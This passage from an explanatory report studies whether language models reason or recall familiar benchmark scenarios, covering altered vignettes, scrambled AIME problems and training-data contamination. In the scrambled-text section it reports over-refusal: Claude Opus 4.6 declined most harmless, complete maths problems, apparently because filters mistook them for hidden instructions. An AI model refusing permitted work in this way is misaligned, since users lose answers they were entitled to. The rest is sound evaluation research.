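All nine models did worse with invented details. On variant reasoning questions, the drop was statistically significant for every model and about the same size. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model overall, lost as many points on these questions as OLMo 3 7B Instruct, the weakest. Because Claude made so few mistakes with real details, its error rate rose more in relative terms, from about 3 percent to 11 percent with invented ones.

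The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 15.7 percent, comes from one small model on inference questions alone. Claude lost 9.6 points on inference questions, 7.2 on arithmetic and 6.7 on dates and ages.

On reasoning questions whose answers stay the same when the details change, score changes ranged from a 6.0-point fall to a 1.5-point rise, and only three models fell significantly. Claude's 1.7-point fall could be due to chance. Some models refused more often and others less often. Tighidet and colleagues see a hint that models are more willing to answer an unanswerable question about something real, because they have a remembered fact to offer, but the pattern isn't statistically significant overall. It still affects total scores. Gemma 4's total fell by only 1.3 points, partly because it declined more of the unanswerable questions when the details were invented.

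### Where does the familiar detail help?

Tighidet and colleagues hardly ever found models ignoring the text and answering from memory. A model that did this would usually give Tomsin's age as 36, which was Curie's age, and would give the correct answer, 39, only by luck. When models got a variant reasoning question about an invented text wrong, their answer matched the real-world one only 1.0 to 3.2 percent of the time. For Claude, that means about six or seven of its 325 wrong answers.

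So the models do read the text. But the measure covers only the invented texts, which contain little to prompt recall of Curie, so it can't show how the models answered the questions about Curie herself. For those questions, a remembered answer and a correctly worked one are the same. A model might misread the article and still answer 36 because it recalls her dates, or it might redo a wrong result that conflicts with them. It has no such help with Tomsin, so its mistakes lead to ordinary wrong answers. This would explain both the lower scores and the near absence of copied answers.

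Another experiment supports the idea that models use both sources. The team varied how many of the details in each text they replaced with invented ones. Accuracy fell as the share of invented details rose towards half, then partly recovered as the rest were replaced too. Knowledge that helps a model with a true text can interfere when part of the text is false. For example, a text that says Marie Curie was born in 1852 contradicts what the model has learned, but a text about an invented person called Velra Tomsin does not.

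Invented names may also be harder to keep track of, even when remembered facts play no role. A faulty template would also damage the invented versions more than the originals. An audit found subtle problems in 15 questions, about 1.4 percent, which the team corrected. Remaining faults could explain a small part of the falls, but probably not 6 to 8 points.

More written reasoning didn't remove the effect. OLMo 3 7B Think, which reasons at length before answering, beat its Instruct counterpart on the reasoning questions by 15.0 points with real details and 12.6 with invented ones, so the gap between real and invented details grew slightly. For GPT-OSS 20B, the overall gap was 3.1 points at low reasoning effort and 4.4 at both medium and high. In the tests of logical arguments, by contrast, written reasoning had almost eliminated Qwen3-14B's bias towards plausible conclusions. Those tests only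 required the model to ignore what it knew, while *MemoReason* also requires it to reason without help from that knowledge.

A benchmark score based on familiar companies can modestly overstate how well a model handles unfamiliar ones. A model that answers questions about a familiar company's accounts correctly 97 percent of the time may manage only 89 percent for a company it has never heard of, even when the questions include all the figures.

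### Scrambled text

Other researchers keep every name and number and alter the text itself. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, put the problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests through 13 transformations, which fall into four groups:

- *Odd vocabulary:* doubling negatives ("not not prime"), swapping words for their opposites, or wrapping words in meaningless brackets
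- *Mixed problems:* interleaving two problems by line, word or single character, and asking for the answer to only one
- *Reversals:* reversing the order of the sentences or words, or the letters within each word
- *Grids:* laying out the characters in zigzags, in snaking rows or columns, or around the edge of a rectangle.

The cough vignette would begin "A dlo-raey-85 rehcaet sah dah a yrd hguoc" if the letters of each word were reversed. When a transformation needed decoding, the prompt described the rule and included an instruction to restore the original problem before solving it.

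The eight models differed widely in how much accuracy they lost. Accuracy fell by an average of 3 percent for GPT-5.4 and 8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 53 percent for Nemotron-7B and 47 percent for Qwen3-30B, two of the five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). All the models coped fairly well with odd vocabulary. The open-weight models did worst when a transformation broke words into separate characters. Qwen3-30B and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got nothing right when the text alternated between two problems character by character.

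Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52 percent, about as much as the weakest open models, but its drop came from refusing most of the prompts that involved rearranging characters. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to hide forbidden instructions.

A refusal like this shouldn't count as a failure of reasoning, because the model never attempted the problem, but it is still a failure for a user who wanted an answer. GPT-4o's refusals to diagnose patients from missing images were sensible, and in *MemoReason* declining is sometimes the correct answer, but these contest problems were complete and harmless. Excluding refusals from the score would also be misleading. Claude mostly refused the character-level prompts, on which other models did badly, so its score would be based on an easier set of prompts. It is better to report correct answers,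 wrong answers and refusals separately.

Difficulty in decoding needs similar care. If a model can't solve a problem without first restoring it, then

*P*(correct) = *P*(decoded) × *P*(solved, given that it decoded the problem)

A model that solves 90 percent of ordinary problems but can decode only 60 percent of the scrambled ones will score 54 percent, even if it is just as good at mathematics. Golikov and colleagues say the decoding is trivial for a person with pen and paper, but a model reads text in tokens, and scrambling the characters breaks the usual tokens into unfamiliar pieces. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99 percent when the text snaked along the rows and 65 percent when the same text snaked down the columns, a difference that can't be due to the mathematics. The researchers also counted an answer as wrong if the model reached a limit of 32,000 tokens, and decoding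 uses up some of those tokens.

Whether decoding is itself reasoning depends on the definition. Nwadike and colleagues don't count following a fixed list of steps as reasoning, and most of these decoding rules require just that. For scenario items, it matters more whether the model can work out what follows from the situation. A tester could find out by scoring the restored text separately from the solution. The open models' low scores therefore show that they handle scrambled text badly, but not that they would fail on ordinary new problems.

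The high scores also prove less than they seem to. Once GPT-5.4 has restored a problem, its working contains the original contest question with the same wording and numbers, so the published answer still applies. If the model had memorised that answer, it could use it then. A template with new numbers is a much better test for memorised answers, though it looks less dramatic.

In another test, which required no decoding, Golikov and colleagues gave models several ordinary contest problems in a single prompt and graded only the last one. All the open-weight models did worse on that problem than when it was given alone, and the proprietary models were less affected. The researchers attribute this to models still giving some attention to their work on the earlier problems. This is a weakness in long tasks, but it is little evidence of whether models recall or reason.

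### Right once and right every time

The tests so far give a model a point for each version it gets right, but a stricter rule gives a point only if it gets every version right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses such a rule on 544 questions, grouped in families of four close variants. Most people find the questions easy. One, for example, asks how many mugs in a picture aren't steaming. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family.

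Some of that fall is arithmetic. If a model gets each answer right with probability *p* and its mistakes are random, it gets *k* answers in a row right with probability *p*ᵏ. With *p* at 97 percent, it gets four out of four right 89 percent of the time, eight out of eight 78 percent of the time, and sixteen out of sixteen 61 percent of the time. The rate falls because more versions give the model more chances to make a mistake, even when no version is harder than another.

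A drop from 97 to 86 percent doesn't show by itself that small changes of wording confuse the models, because random slips would produce a drop of that size when about five answers must all be right. The score falls less if the mistakes aren't random. A model that always fails the same three questions in every hundred, and never fails the others, scores 97 percent however often the tester repeats them. Kelly and colleagues also report that each of the five best models solved at least one version in every family, so no family was entirely beyond them, though a model could still fail one particular variant every time.

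The strict score is still useful. A hospital that sends a thousand routine questions a day to a model with 97 percent accuracy will get about thirty wrong answers a day. Whether the wording or chance caused those errors matters little to the patients, but a great deal to anyone testing whether the model was matching a pattern.

The exam isn't a fair sample of easy questions, either. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions, so the models can't have memorised them, but kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text. Models are therefore probably more reliable on short written scenarios than the 86 percent suggests. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* also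 reports that models made significant progress on these questions over the previous six months.

To tell random mistakes from sensitivity to wording, a tester can ask the original question as many times as there are variants. If a model gets the cough vignette right in 19 of 20 identical tries and in 19 of 20 tries with the patient's name, age and job changed, the changes made no difference. If it still gets 19 of the identical ones right but only 12 of the altered ones, some of those details affected its answers when they shouldn't have.

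## Do models notice when a familiar scenario differs in a decisive detail?

Changing only the names and numbers in a scenario leaves the familiar answer, or at least the familiar method, correct. A more informative test changes the detail that made it correct. For example, the teacher's cough could start before she takes her first tablet. Recall and reasoning would then lead to different answers, so the tester can learn from which wrong answer a model gives, as well as from its score.

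People make the same kind of error. Psychologists call it the Einstellung effect, in which people stick to a practised solution when it no longer suits the problem. In 1942 Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people measured out water with three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, they could get 100 units by filling the largest jar, then pouring off the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice. After several puzzles like this, many people tried the same method when they needed 25 units and had jars of 28, 76 and 3. That method gives 42 units, but they could have got 25 by filling the 28-unit jar and pouring off 3.

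### A bleed in a patient with no brain

In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) tried to provoke this effect in models. They wrote 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the United States medical licensing exam and called the set mARC-QA, short for "medical abstraction and reasoning corpus". Each question uses at least one of three devices:

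- *A familiar cue and a fact that overrules it:* the case contains something that usually points to a diagnosis, and also a fact that rules the diagnosis out.
- *Missing information:* a standard treatment looks tempting, but the case doesn't yet justify it, and the right choice is to find out more.
- *A threshold that doesn't apply:* a measurement is at or just past the usual cut-off for treatment, but this patient's circumstances call for a different cut-off.

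One question describes a lethargic patient who takes a blood thinner and has no brain. The patient's EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, is abnormal. Medical texts often link blood thinners with bleeding in the brain, and GPT-4o took the abnormal EEG as a sign of a possible bleed.

The intended reasoning is that a patient without a brain can't have a brain bleed. The abnormal EEG isn't a new sign of trouble, because nobody without a brain could have a normal one. The question gives no duration for the lethargy, so it may be the patient's usual state. The right answer is to ask for more history before considering treatment.

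The item is less clear-cut than Kim and colleagues suggest. A patient with no brain would be dead, not lethargic, so a doctor might assume that the question is about someone born without most of the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain. Asking for more history would still be sensible, but such a person can bleed inside the skull.

Other questions are harder to dispute. In one, the patient appears to be unconscious, and GPT-4o missed the right first step, which is to try to wake them. In another, about a blood pressure reading and an amputated limb, o1 suggested rechecking the pressure with a special forehead cuff, which does not exist.

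### Five physicians and 100 questions

Five physicians took the test online, with a two-hour limit, and averaged 66 percent. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 (52 percent), DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro (both 50) and o1 (48). All four date from 2024 or early 2025. Kim and colleagues found that the physicians' lead over each model was statistically significant, but five people are a very small sample. The reported standard error is 5.3 points. If this reflects the differences between the physicians, the true average for doctors like them could plausibly be between 51 and 81 percent.

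Kim and colleagues examined the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, to see whether the questions were flawed. Over 15 runs, DeepSeek-R1 consistently got nine of these questions right and eight wrong. The researchers argue that flawed questions would have made its answers vary between runs. But if a question's answer key were wrong, a good model would consistently be marked wrong.

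The 20 questions that most of the physicians missed may be no different from the other 80. If all 100 were equally hard, and each physician had a 66 percent chance of getting any one right, a majority of the five would miss about 22 questions by chance, and the group would average about 35 percent on those. In fact, a majority missed 20, and the group averaged 36 percent on them. DeepSeek-R1 also did about as well on these 20 (51 percent) as on the other 80. A panel of five is too small to show which questions are faulty.

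Kim and colleagues wrote the questions to make models fail, and they accept that such cases are unlikely in practice. The scores therefore don't estimate how often models would fail real patients. A bigger problem is that the questions have no ordinary versions for comparison. Without a version in which the patient has a brain, we can't tell whether the blood thinner misled GPT-4o or the model would have failed anyway. The researchers required only basic medical knowledge to reduce this problem, but they acknowledge that they haven't yet validated the questions as a measure of the Einstellung effect.

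Two features of the test may also have lowered the models' scores. In 53 of the questions, one option is to seek more information. A model that avoids such options, as some models avoided "none of the other answers", would lose marks for that reason alone. The models also saw worked examples from MMLU, a set of ordinary exam questions, before they answered. Like Luchins's practice puzzles, those examples may have strengthened habits that lead to wrong answers on the questions that followed.

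In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) gave the questions to 61 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The average score was 36.8 percent, compared with 78.4 percent on the ordinary vignettes of MedQA. Many of the models are small, so the average is a poor guide to how the best ones did, but the questions were clearly still much harder than a normal exam. Some answers were also unstable. Grok 4's score varied by 11 points when the researchers shuffled the options, but by only 2 points when they repeated the test in the same order.

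### Cases in pairs

*MedEinst*, by Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), includes the ordinary version of each altered case, which mARC-QA does not. It contains 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. The team started with cases in which two diagnoses were almost equally probable. A language model then replaced the features that favoured the correct diagnosis with features of the other diagnosis, and left the rest of the case unchanged. Four physicians checked 1,500 pairs and judged 96.1 percent of them valid.

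The main measure is the trap rate:

*T* = *P*(original diagnosis on the altered case | correct diagnosis on the original case)

Chen and colleagues tested 17 models and found that the leading ones did well on the original cases but had high trap rates, meaning they often gave the original answer to an altered case. This is better evidence of recall than a low score on altered cases alone, because a low score can also come from other mistakes. In *MemoReason*, by contrast, models hardly ever gave the remembered answer, but the invented names left little to remind them of the original.

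Ignorance could still produce a high trap rate. A model that can't tell two diseases apart, and always names the same one, will solve the original case and then fall into the trap every time. To rule this out, the tester would have to ask the model separately which disease the altered symptoms suggest.

Lack of knowledge may not fully explain these errors. Chen and colleagues had three models, including GPT-5, vet the altered cases, and kept a case only if at least two agreed that it pointed to the new diagnosis. GPT-5 also took the test, so it may have approved some of the cases it got wrong when it had to make the diagnosis itself.

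### Riddles without a puzzle

Famous riddles and dilemmas suit this kind of test because models have almost certainly seen them in training. Shelly Soffer, Vera Sorin and colleagues altered several to study commercial models in *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning* (2025), which Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system, describes on its website.

In one riddle, a boy and his father are in a car accident, and the surgeon at the hospital can't operate on the boy because he is the surgeon's son. The surgeon is the boy's mother, which many people miss because they assume that surgeons are men. Researchers changed the story to state that the surgeon was the boy's father, but some models still answered that the surgeon was his mother. The assumption that surgeons are men can't explain this mistake, since it would have led the models to answer "father". They were most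 likely repeating the famous answer to the original riddle.

The team also altered a standard ethics case in which religious parents refuse a life-saving blood transfusion for their child. In the new version the parents had already consented, but many models still recommended overriding a refusal. Mount Sinai gives no error rates for either example, so the examples show that models make this error but not how often.

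Newer models do very well on ordinary ethics scenarios. In BMJ's *Testing AI in real-world medical ethics* (2026), ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 22 out of 22 on a test about professional boundaries, and DeepSeek v3.2 scored 21. But those scenarios weren't altered versions of famous cases, so a model could do well on them and still overlook a decisive detail in an altered case, such as the parents' consent.

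### When the old method stops working

Mathematics allows a more exact version of the test, because a small edit to a problem can make the original solution method fail. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) took 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a public set of high-school competition questions. Twelve PhD students wrote two new versions of each problem. The simple version has a different answer, but the original method still works. The hard version looks just as similar to the original but needs a different method.

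In one original problem, three of the ten people sitting around a table are chosen at random to give presentations, and the task is to find the probability that they are sitting in consecutive seats. There are 120 possible groups of three and 10 of them are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a specific order, and the first and third presenters must each be sitting next to the second. The three must still be in consecutive seats, but the one in the middle must also present second. This happens in a third of those cases, so the answer is 1/36.

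Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced the new condition to the old one and answered 1/12. When Huang and colleagues repeated the problem 20 times, the model got it right half the time, and about three of its ten mistakes were of this kind. So it could notice the difference, but didn't do so reliably.

These are the percentages correct for five of the 18 models:

| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
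|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.1 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

MetaMath, a model specialised in mathematics, lost most of its score on the simple versions, which suggests that it had memorised particular problems. o1-mini lost nothing on the simple versions but about 16 points on the hard ones, so a test that changed only the numbers would not have revealed its weakness.

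The 16 points don't measure recall, though, because the hard versions require more advanced mathematics by design, and a model that reasoned well about the originals could also lose marks on them. Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers and estimated that memorisation caused 40 percent of o1-mini's errors and 25 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. With so few answers, the true figure for o1-mini could easily be 20 or 60 percent. Even if the 40 percent estimate is right, memorisation made o1-mini fail only about 24 of the 279 problems.

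Another experiment gives more direct evidence of fixation. The team showed models the original problem and its solution before they tried the new version. This helped nearly all the models on the simple versions. On the hard versions, it helped the large proprietary models solve many problems they had previously missed, but it also made them fail many they had previously solved. Most models gained less than 5 points overall. Some answers would have changed on a second run anyway, but the losses are what we would expect from Luchins's experiments.

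These models are now old, and current ones would probably solve most of the hard versions, since GPT-5 did well on the original AIME problems, which come from a harder contest than most of the problems here. Solving them would be good evidence that current models don't apply the old method blindly, because it gives the wrong answer on the hard versions.

### Did the model take the detail for a mistake?

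A model might also fail these tests by correcting what looks like a user's mistake. People often make slips when writing to a chatbot, and a good assistant often answers the question they meant to ask. If the cough in the altered vignette began "eight months ago", a reader might assume the writer meant "eight weeks ago", about when the teacher began taking the tablets. People can also overlook a single changed word in a familiar question.

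This defence is plausible for the riddle, which no longer contains a puzzle, and for the lethargic patient without a brain. It is much weaker for the transfusion case, because nobody writes by accident that the parents have consented. The hard mathematics problems make sense as written, so a model has no reason to correct them. A model that suspects a mistake should mention it, because the user may have meant what they wrote.

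To find out why a model answered wrongly, a tester can ask it to restate the facts afterwards. If it says the parents refused, it misread the case. If it says they consented but still recommends overriding them, it either failed to use that fact or dismissed it as an error. In a separate run, the tester can ask for the facts before the answer. This changes the task, because the model then answers with the correct facts already written out, but a much better score would suggest that it had overlooked the detail before.

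Chen and colleagues looked for a similar difference in GPT-5's written explanations. In about 35 percent of its errors, GPT-5 never mentioned the deciding symptoms. In other errors, it mentioned them but analysed them too little or explained them away. GPT-5 could have deliberately disregarded the symptoms only in these other errors, unless it did so without writing that down.

Another control is to tell the model that every detail in the question is deliberate. If the model still gives the familiar answer, it probably wasn't correcting what looked like a mistake. If it now answers correctly, the result is ambiguous, because the warning might also make a model that had relied on recall check the details more carefully.

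In *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, Nadkarni and Omar measured how a different warning affected models from 2026. Unlike in the usual design, the added detail is a distraction and the right answer stays the same. In one case, a 22-year-old man has had a fever, a cough and aching muscles for five days. The most probable of the four diagnoses is an ordinary respiratory infection. The altered version adds that he returned from Nigeria a week ago, which makes malaria a tempting answer.

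On 21 such cases, 47 clinicians and medical students chose the tempting answer 2 percent of the time without the added detail and 28 percent with it. GPT-5.5's rate rose from 0 to 54 percent, and Claude Opus 4.8's from 0 to 57 percent. The researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the models may make this error less often in normal use. Some of the expected answers are also debatable. For example, a doctor would want to rule out malaria in a feverish patient just back from Nigeria. With the added details, only 55 percent of the human answers matched the expected ones.

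The warning told models to consider how common each disease is and not to let vivid details decide the matter unless they really changed the probabilities. Across all 100 cases in the study, it had this effect on the three strongest models:

| Instruction | Tempting answer without the detail (%) | Tempting answer with the detail (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the most probable diagnosis | 22.6 | 50.7 | 28.1 |
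| Don't be swayed by vivid details | 15.9 | 25.6 | 9.7 |
| Watch for rare or serious diseases | 42.2 | 73.5 | 31.3 |

The warning removed about two-thirds of the detail's effect, so the models could often weigh the detail properly but didn't do so unprompted. The warning also changed how often they chose the tempting answer when the detail was absent. Because a warning can make a model favour one kind of answer whatever the case contains, a tester should include it with the original version too. A model that notices the parents' consent in the altered transfusion case should still recognise their refusal in the original.

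The tester can also rewrite the case to make the odd detail clearly deliberate. The parents might sign the consent form, ask how long the transfusion will take and offer to donate blood. In the cough vignette, the teacher might buy cough syrup months before a doctor first measures her blood pressure.

To distinguish recall from a general habit of correcting odd questions, a tester could write a new dilemma in which parents consent to some other treatment, with no famous version in which they refuse. If a model accepts the parents' consent in the new case but overlooks it in the transfusion case, the cause is probably its memory of the famous version.

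## How much can training on similar questions raise a score?

Most test questions aren't as famous as the surgeon riddle or the transfusion case, but a model may have trained on others that closely resemble them. Suppose a model's training data included one of these texts, each of which overlaps with the cough vignette to a different degree:

| Degree of overlap | Training text | What the model could carry over |
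|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The same vignette with its answer | The answer |
| Paraphrase | The same teacher, drug and dates in other words | The answer, if the model recognises the case |
| Semantic duplicate | A retired bus driver whose dry cough began after he started enalapril, a closely related drug | The solution |
| Same template | A woman whose ankles swelled after she started a different drug, and who also has varicose veins | The routine of checking drugs and dates |
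| Same topic | An encyclopaedia article about coughs | Background facts |

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) define a semantic duplicate as a training example with the same logical core as a test item, so that learning to solve the example is enough to solve the item. The definition includes paraphrases, but its boundaries are a matter of judgement. They call training on semantic duplicates "soft contamination".

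### Why a reworded question gets through

Developers usually search their training data for text that matches test items, and delete what they find. A common method compares n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens. For example, a filter might remove any training text that shares a run of 13 words with a test item. Other filters look for shared strings of characters.

These methods catch copies and lightly edited copies. But they would miss this version of the vignette:

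> A 58-year-old schoolteacher who started lisinopril two months ago complains of a dry cough that has lasted six weeks.

The reworded question has the same patient, drug and dates as the original, but the longest run of words they share is "two months". A filter strict enough to catch a match that short would also delete a lot of unrelated text. For example, many unrelated vignettes end with the same nine words, "What is the most appropriate next step in management?"

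Spiesberger and colleagues tested how much this matters. They reproduced several published filters and applied them to semantic duplicates that they had found in the training data of Olmo 3, a family of models whose makers publish that data. The duplicates were of problems from two programming tests, CodeForces and MBPP:

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed (%) | MBPP duplicates removed (%) |
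|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (shared strings of 50 characters) | 6.5 | 0.3 |
| GPT-3 (13-grams) | 6.1 | 0.1 |
| Olmo 3 (full procedure) | 5.8 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (full procedure) | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| All the methods tested, combined | 10.9 | 0.6 |

The Olmo team filtered its data before releasing it and may already have removed the duplicates that are easiest to catch, so the percentages could be higher for unfiltered data. When a developer reports removing n-gram matches, readers learn very little about whether reworded questions remain. Keeping a test private doesn't solve the problem either, because someone can write a question that needs the same solution without having seen the test.

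Developers can also compare the meanings of training texts and test items, though a thorough check is much easier for a small set of training tasks than for all of a model's training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items, or about five million possible pairs, that combined text matching, a search for near-duplicates and an assessment of meaning. Spiesberger and colleagues had about 350 million training texts to compare with each test item, even though they used only a small sample of Olmo 3's pre-training data.

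### Searching Olmo 3's training data

The researchers used embeddings to find duplicates with different wording. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers. The researchers embedded a 1 percent sample of Olmo 3's pre-training data and all of its post-training data, about 260 gigabytes in total. They picked out the training texts closest to each test item and had Gemini 3 Flash judge which were semantic duplicates. Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, rechecked the pairs that Flash had accepted.

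The researchers found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP and for 76 percent of those in CodeForces. They also found that Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since fixed this. The researchers found no duplicates for MuSR, a set of long stories.

The MBPP figure is less alarming than it sounds because MBPP's problems are short exercises for beginners, such as writing a function that calculates the volume of a sphere. A large sample of programming text would be expected to contain that somewhere. Duplicates of CodeForces problems are more surprising because those problems come from programming competitions, though the easier ones were more likely to have a duplicate.

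The definition of a duplicate is also broad. The largest group of confirmed pairs had different problem statements but the same algorithm. This group made up 63 percent of the CodeForces pairs and 43 percent of the MBPP pairs, while paraphrases in the same language made up only 10 and 19 percent, respectively.

In one MBPP problem, for example, the task is to find the largest amount by which 0s outnumber 1s in any stretch of a string of 0s and 1s. In the matching training text, it is to find the largest sum of any stretch in a list of numbers. The first problem becomes the second if the solver counts each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1. But the solver can't learn that conversion from the training text, and it is the formulation step, arguably the hardest part of the problem. A programmer who learned the algorithm from the training text and then spotted the connection would be reasoning.

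Errors by the judge matter a great deal here, because a problem counts as contaminated if just one of its 100 closest texts is a duplicate. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 1 percent of the texts that aren't duplicates, and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one false match among 100 texts is then

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

so the judge would flag 63 percent of completely clean problems. In a check against human labels, Gemini 3 Flash wrongly accepted up to 5.5 percent of non-duplicates. The second judge must have caught many of those mistakes, but the reported error rates are for the first. It is safer to look only at the single closest text for each problem, which was a duplicate for 28 percent of CodeForces problems and 90 percent of MBPP problems.

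Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because the first judge also missed many real duplicates and they searched only 1 percent of the pre-training data. The figures could still be too high, however. The study clearly shows that duplicates are common for simple programming exercises and that the usual filters leave them in. Their frequency for harder problems is less certain, and the study found none for the long stories in MuSR.

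### Practising on murder mysteries

MuSR is the closest of the four tests to the scenario items in this report. The team used its 250 murder mysteries, each a long story with two suspects. The solver has to piece together clues about means, motive and opportunity. The makers of MuSR built each story from a tree of facts and inferences, and published the trees, so Spiesberger and colleagues could produce new stories with the same solution. They made three kinds of semantic duplicate:

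- a new story from the same tree
- a new story in which one suspicious fact, which doesn't affect the solution, has changed
- a new story in which all the facts about the innocent suspect have changed, but that suspect is still innocent.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the mysteries, then tested it on the originals of both halves. They did the same with ZebraLogic and MBPP. For each test they also chose a related one, to see whether any improvement carried over. These are the percentages correct, with the related test's score before training in brackets:

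| Training examples | Before | Practised half | Other half | Related test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR: exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 (28.3) |
| MuSR: new story, same tree | 66.0 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 (28.3) |
| MuSR: innocent suspect's facts changed | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 (28.3) |
| ZebraLogic: exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 (50.1) |
| ZebraLogic: paraphrases | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 (50.1) |
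| MBPP: exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 (55.3) |
| MBPP: semantic duplicates | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 (55.3) |

The model's MuSR score rose by about 20 points on both halves, whichever kind of duplicate it had trained on. Spiesberger and colleagues interpret this as shallow generalization because the model improved on unseen mysteries but not on the related test.

The equal rise also suggests that the model improved by learning how MuSR mysteries work in general, rather than by seeing the solutions to particular ones. The training set contained duplicates of the mysteries in the practised half but not of those in the other half, only other mysteries of the same type. If seeing a particular mystery's solution had helped, the practised half should have improved more. Training on new mysteries unrelated to any in the test might have worked just as well, but the comparison didn't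 test this.

Much of the gain probably came from the worked solutions. Each training example included step-by-step reasoning by Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 91.6 percent on these mysteries. When the team instead used reasoning by GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84.0 percent, Olmo 3 reached only 81 to 83 percent. In both cases, Olmo 3 scored a little below the model that wrote the solutions.

As a control, the researchers trained Olmo 3 on the texts in its own data that were closest to MuSR but weren't duplicates. Its scores barely changed, at 68.6 and 65.3 percent. The researchers concluded that similarity of topic doesn't explain the improvement. But these texts had a similarity to MuSR of only about 0.4, on a scale where 1 means identical embeddings, and for the programming tests hardly any texts below that level were duplicates. A better control would have used detective stories with a different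 logical structure.

The evidence that the improvement didn't extend beyond MuSR is weak too. The related test was True Detective, a harder set of mysteries on which Olmo 3 scored 28 percent before training, compared with about 24 percent for guessing. A model can become better at solving mysteries and still fail nearly all of these. ZebraLogic's related test asks about school science, which has little to do with logic puzzles, and many of the puzzles in the "other half" were already in Olmo 3's training data.

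MBPP had the most suitable related test, HumanEval, which also consists of short programming problems and which Olmo 3 could already do fairly well. This was the only case in which the study could easily have detected transfer, and there was some: training on semantic duplicates raised the HumanEval score by nearly 12 points, more than it raised the MBPP score. Training on exact copies of MBPP items added 17 points on the practised half of MBPP, about 2 on the other half and nothing on HumanEval, as one would expect if the model had memorised the answers.

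### A realistic amount of practice

A training set made up entirely of duplicates is unrealistic, so the team also tried to estimate how often duplicates occur naturally. For the average MBPP problem, 40 percent of the closest 0.1 percent of texts were duplicates. Multiplying the two gives

0.40 × 0.001 = 0.0004

or 4 duplicates per 10,000 training examples for each test item. The researchers then applied this rate to MuSR. They took 10,000 ordinary training examples and replaced 500 of them with duplicates of 125 mysteries, four for each. After ten passes through the data, three models had these scores on the 125 mysteries that had no duplicates in the training set:

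| Model | Before training | No duplicates (%) | Semantic duplicates (%) | Exact copies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Semantic duplicates added 10 to 11 points, a statistically significant gain for all three models. The Olmo 3 result is the least secure, since the duplicates had made no difference halfway through training and part of the final gap arose because the model trained without them got worse. All three models started close to the 50 percent expected from guessing between two suspects, so a stronger model would have less to gain.

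The rate of 4 duplicates per 10,000 training texts for each test item is hard to justify for MuSR. It comes from beginners' programming exercises, which people have written out many times, whereas the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR. The rate also can't hold for tests in general, because 2,500 items with separate duplicates would fill the entire training set. Simple exercises avoid this problem because one training text can duplicate several of them, but one text can't easily duplicate several long stories about different murders.

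The experiment shows that a model can learn a type of puzzle even when only 5 percent of its training examples are of that type. This matters because developers often add such material on purpose. But the experiment doesn't measure how much soft contamination has raised any model's published MuSR scores.

### Inflation or learning?

If a medical student gets a better exam mark after working through a thousand practice vignettes, few people would call the improvement fake. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) take a similar view of models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They distinguish training on the test data, which is wrong, from training on the test task, which means using knowledge of what a test involves when training a model. They call the second practice "not a malpractice", but say it makes comparisons misleading when one model has had more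 of it than another.

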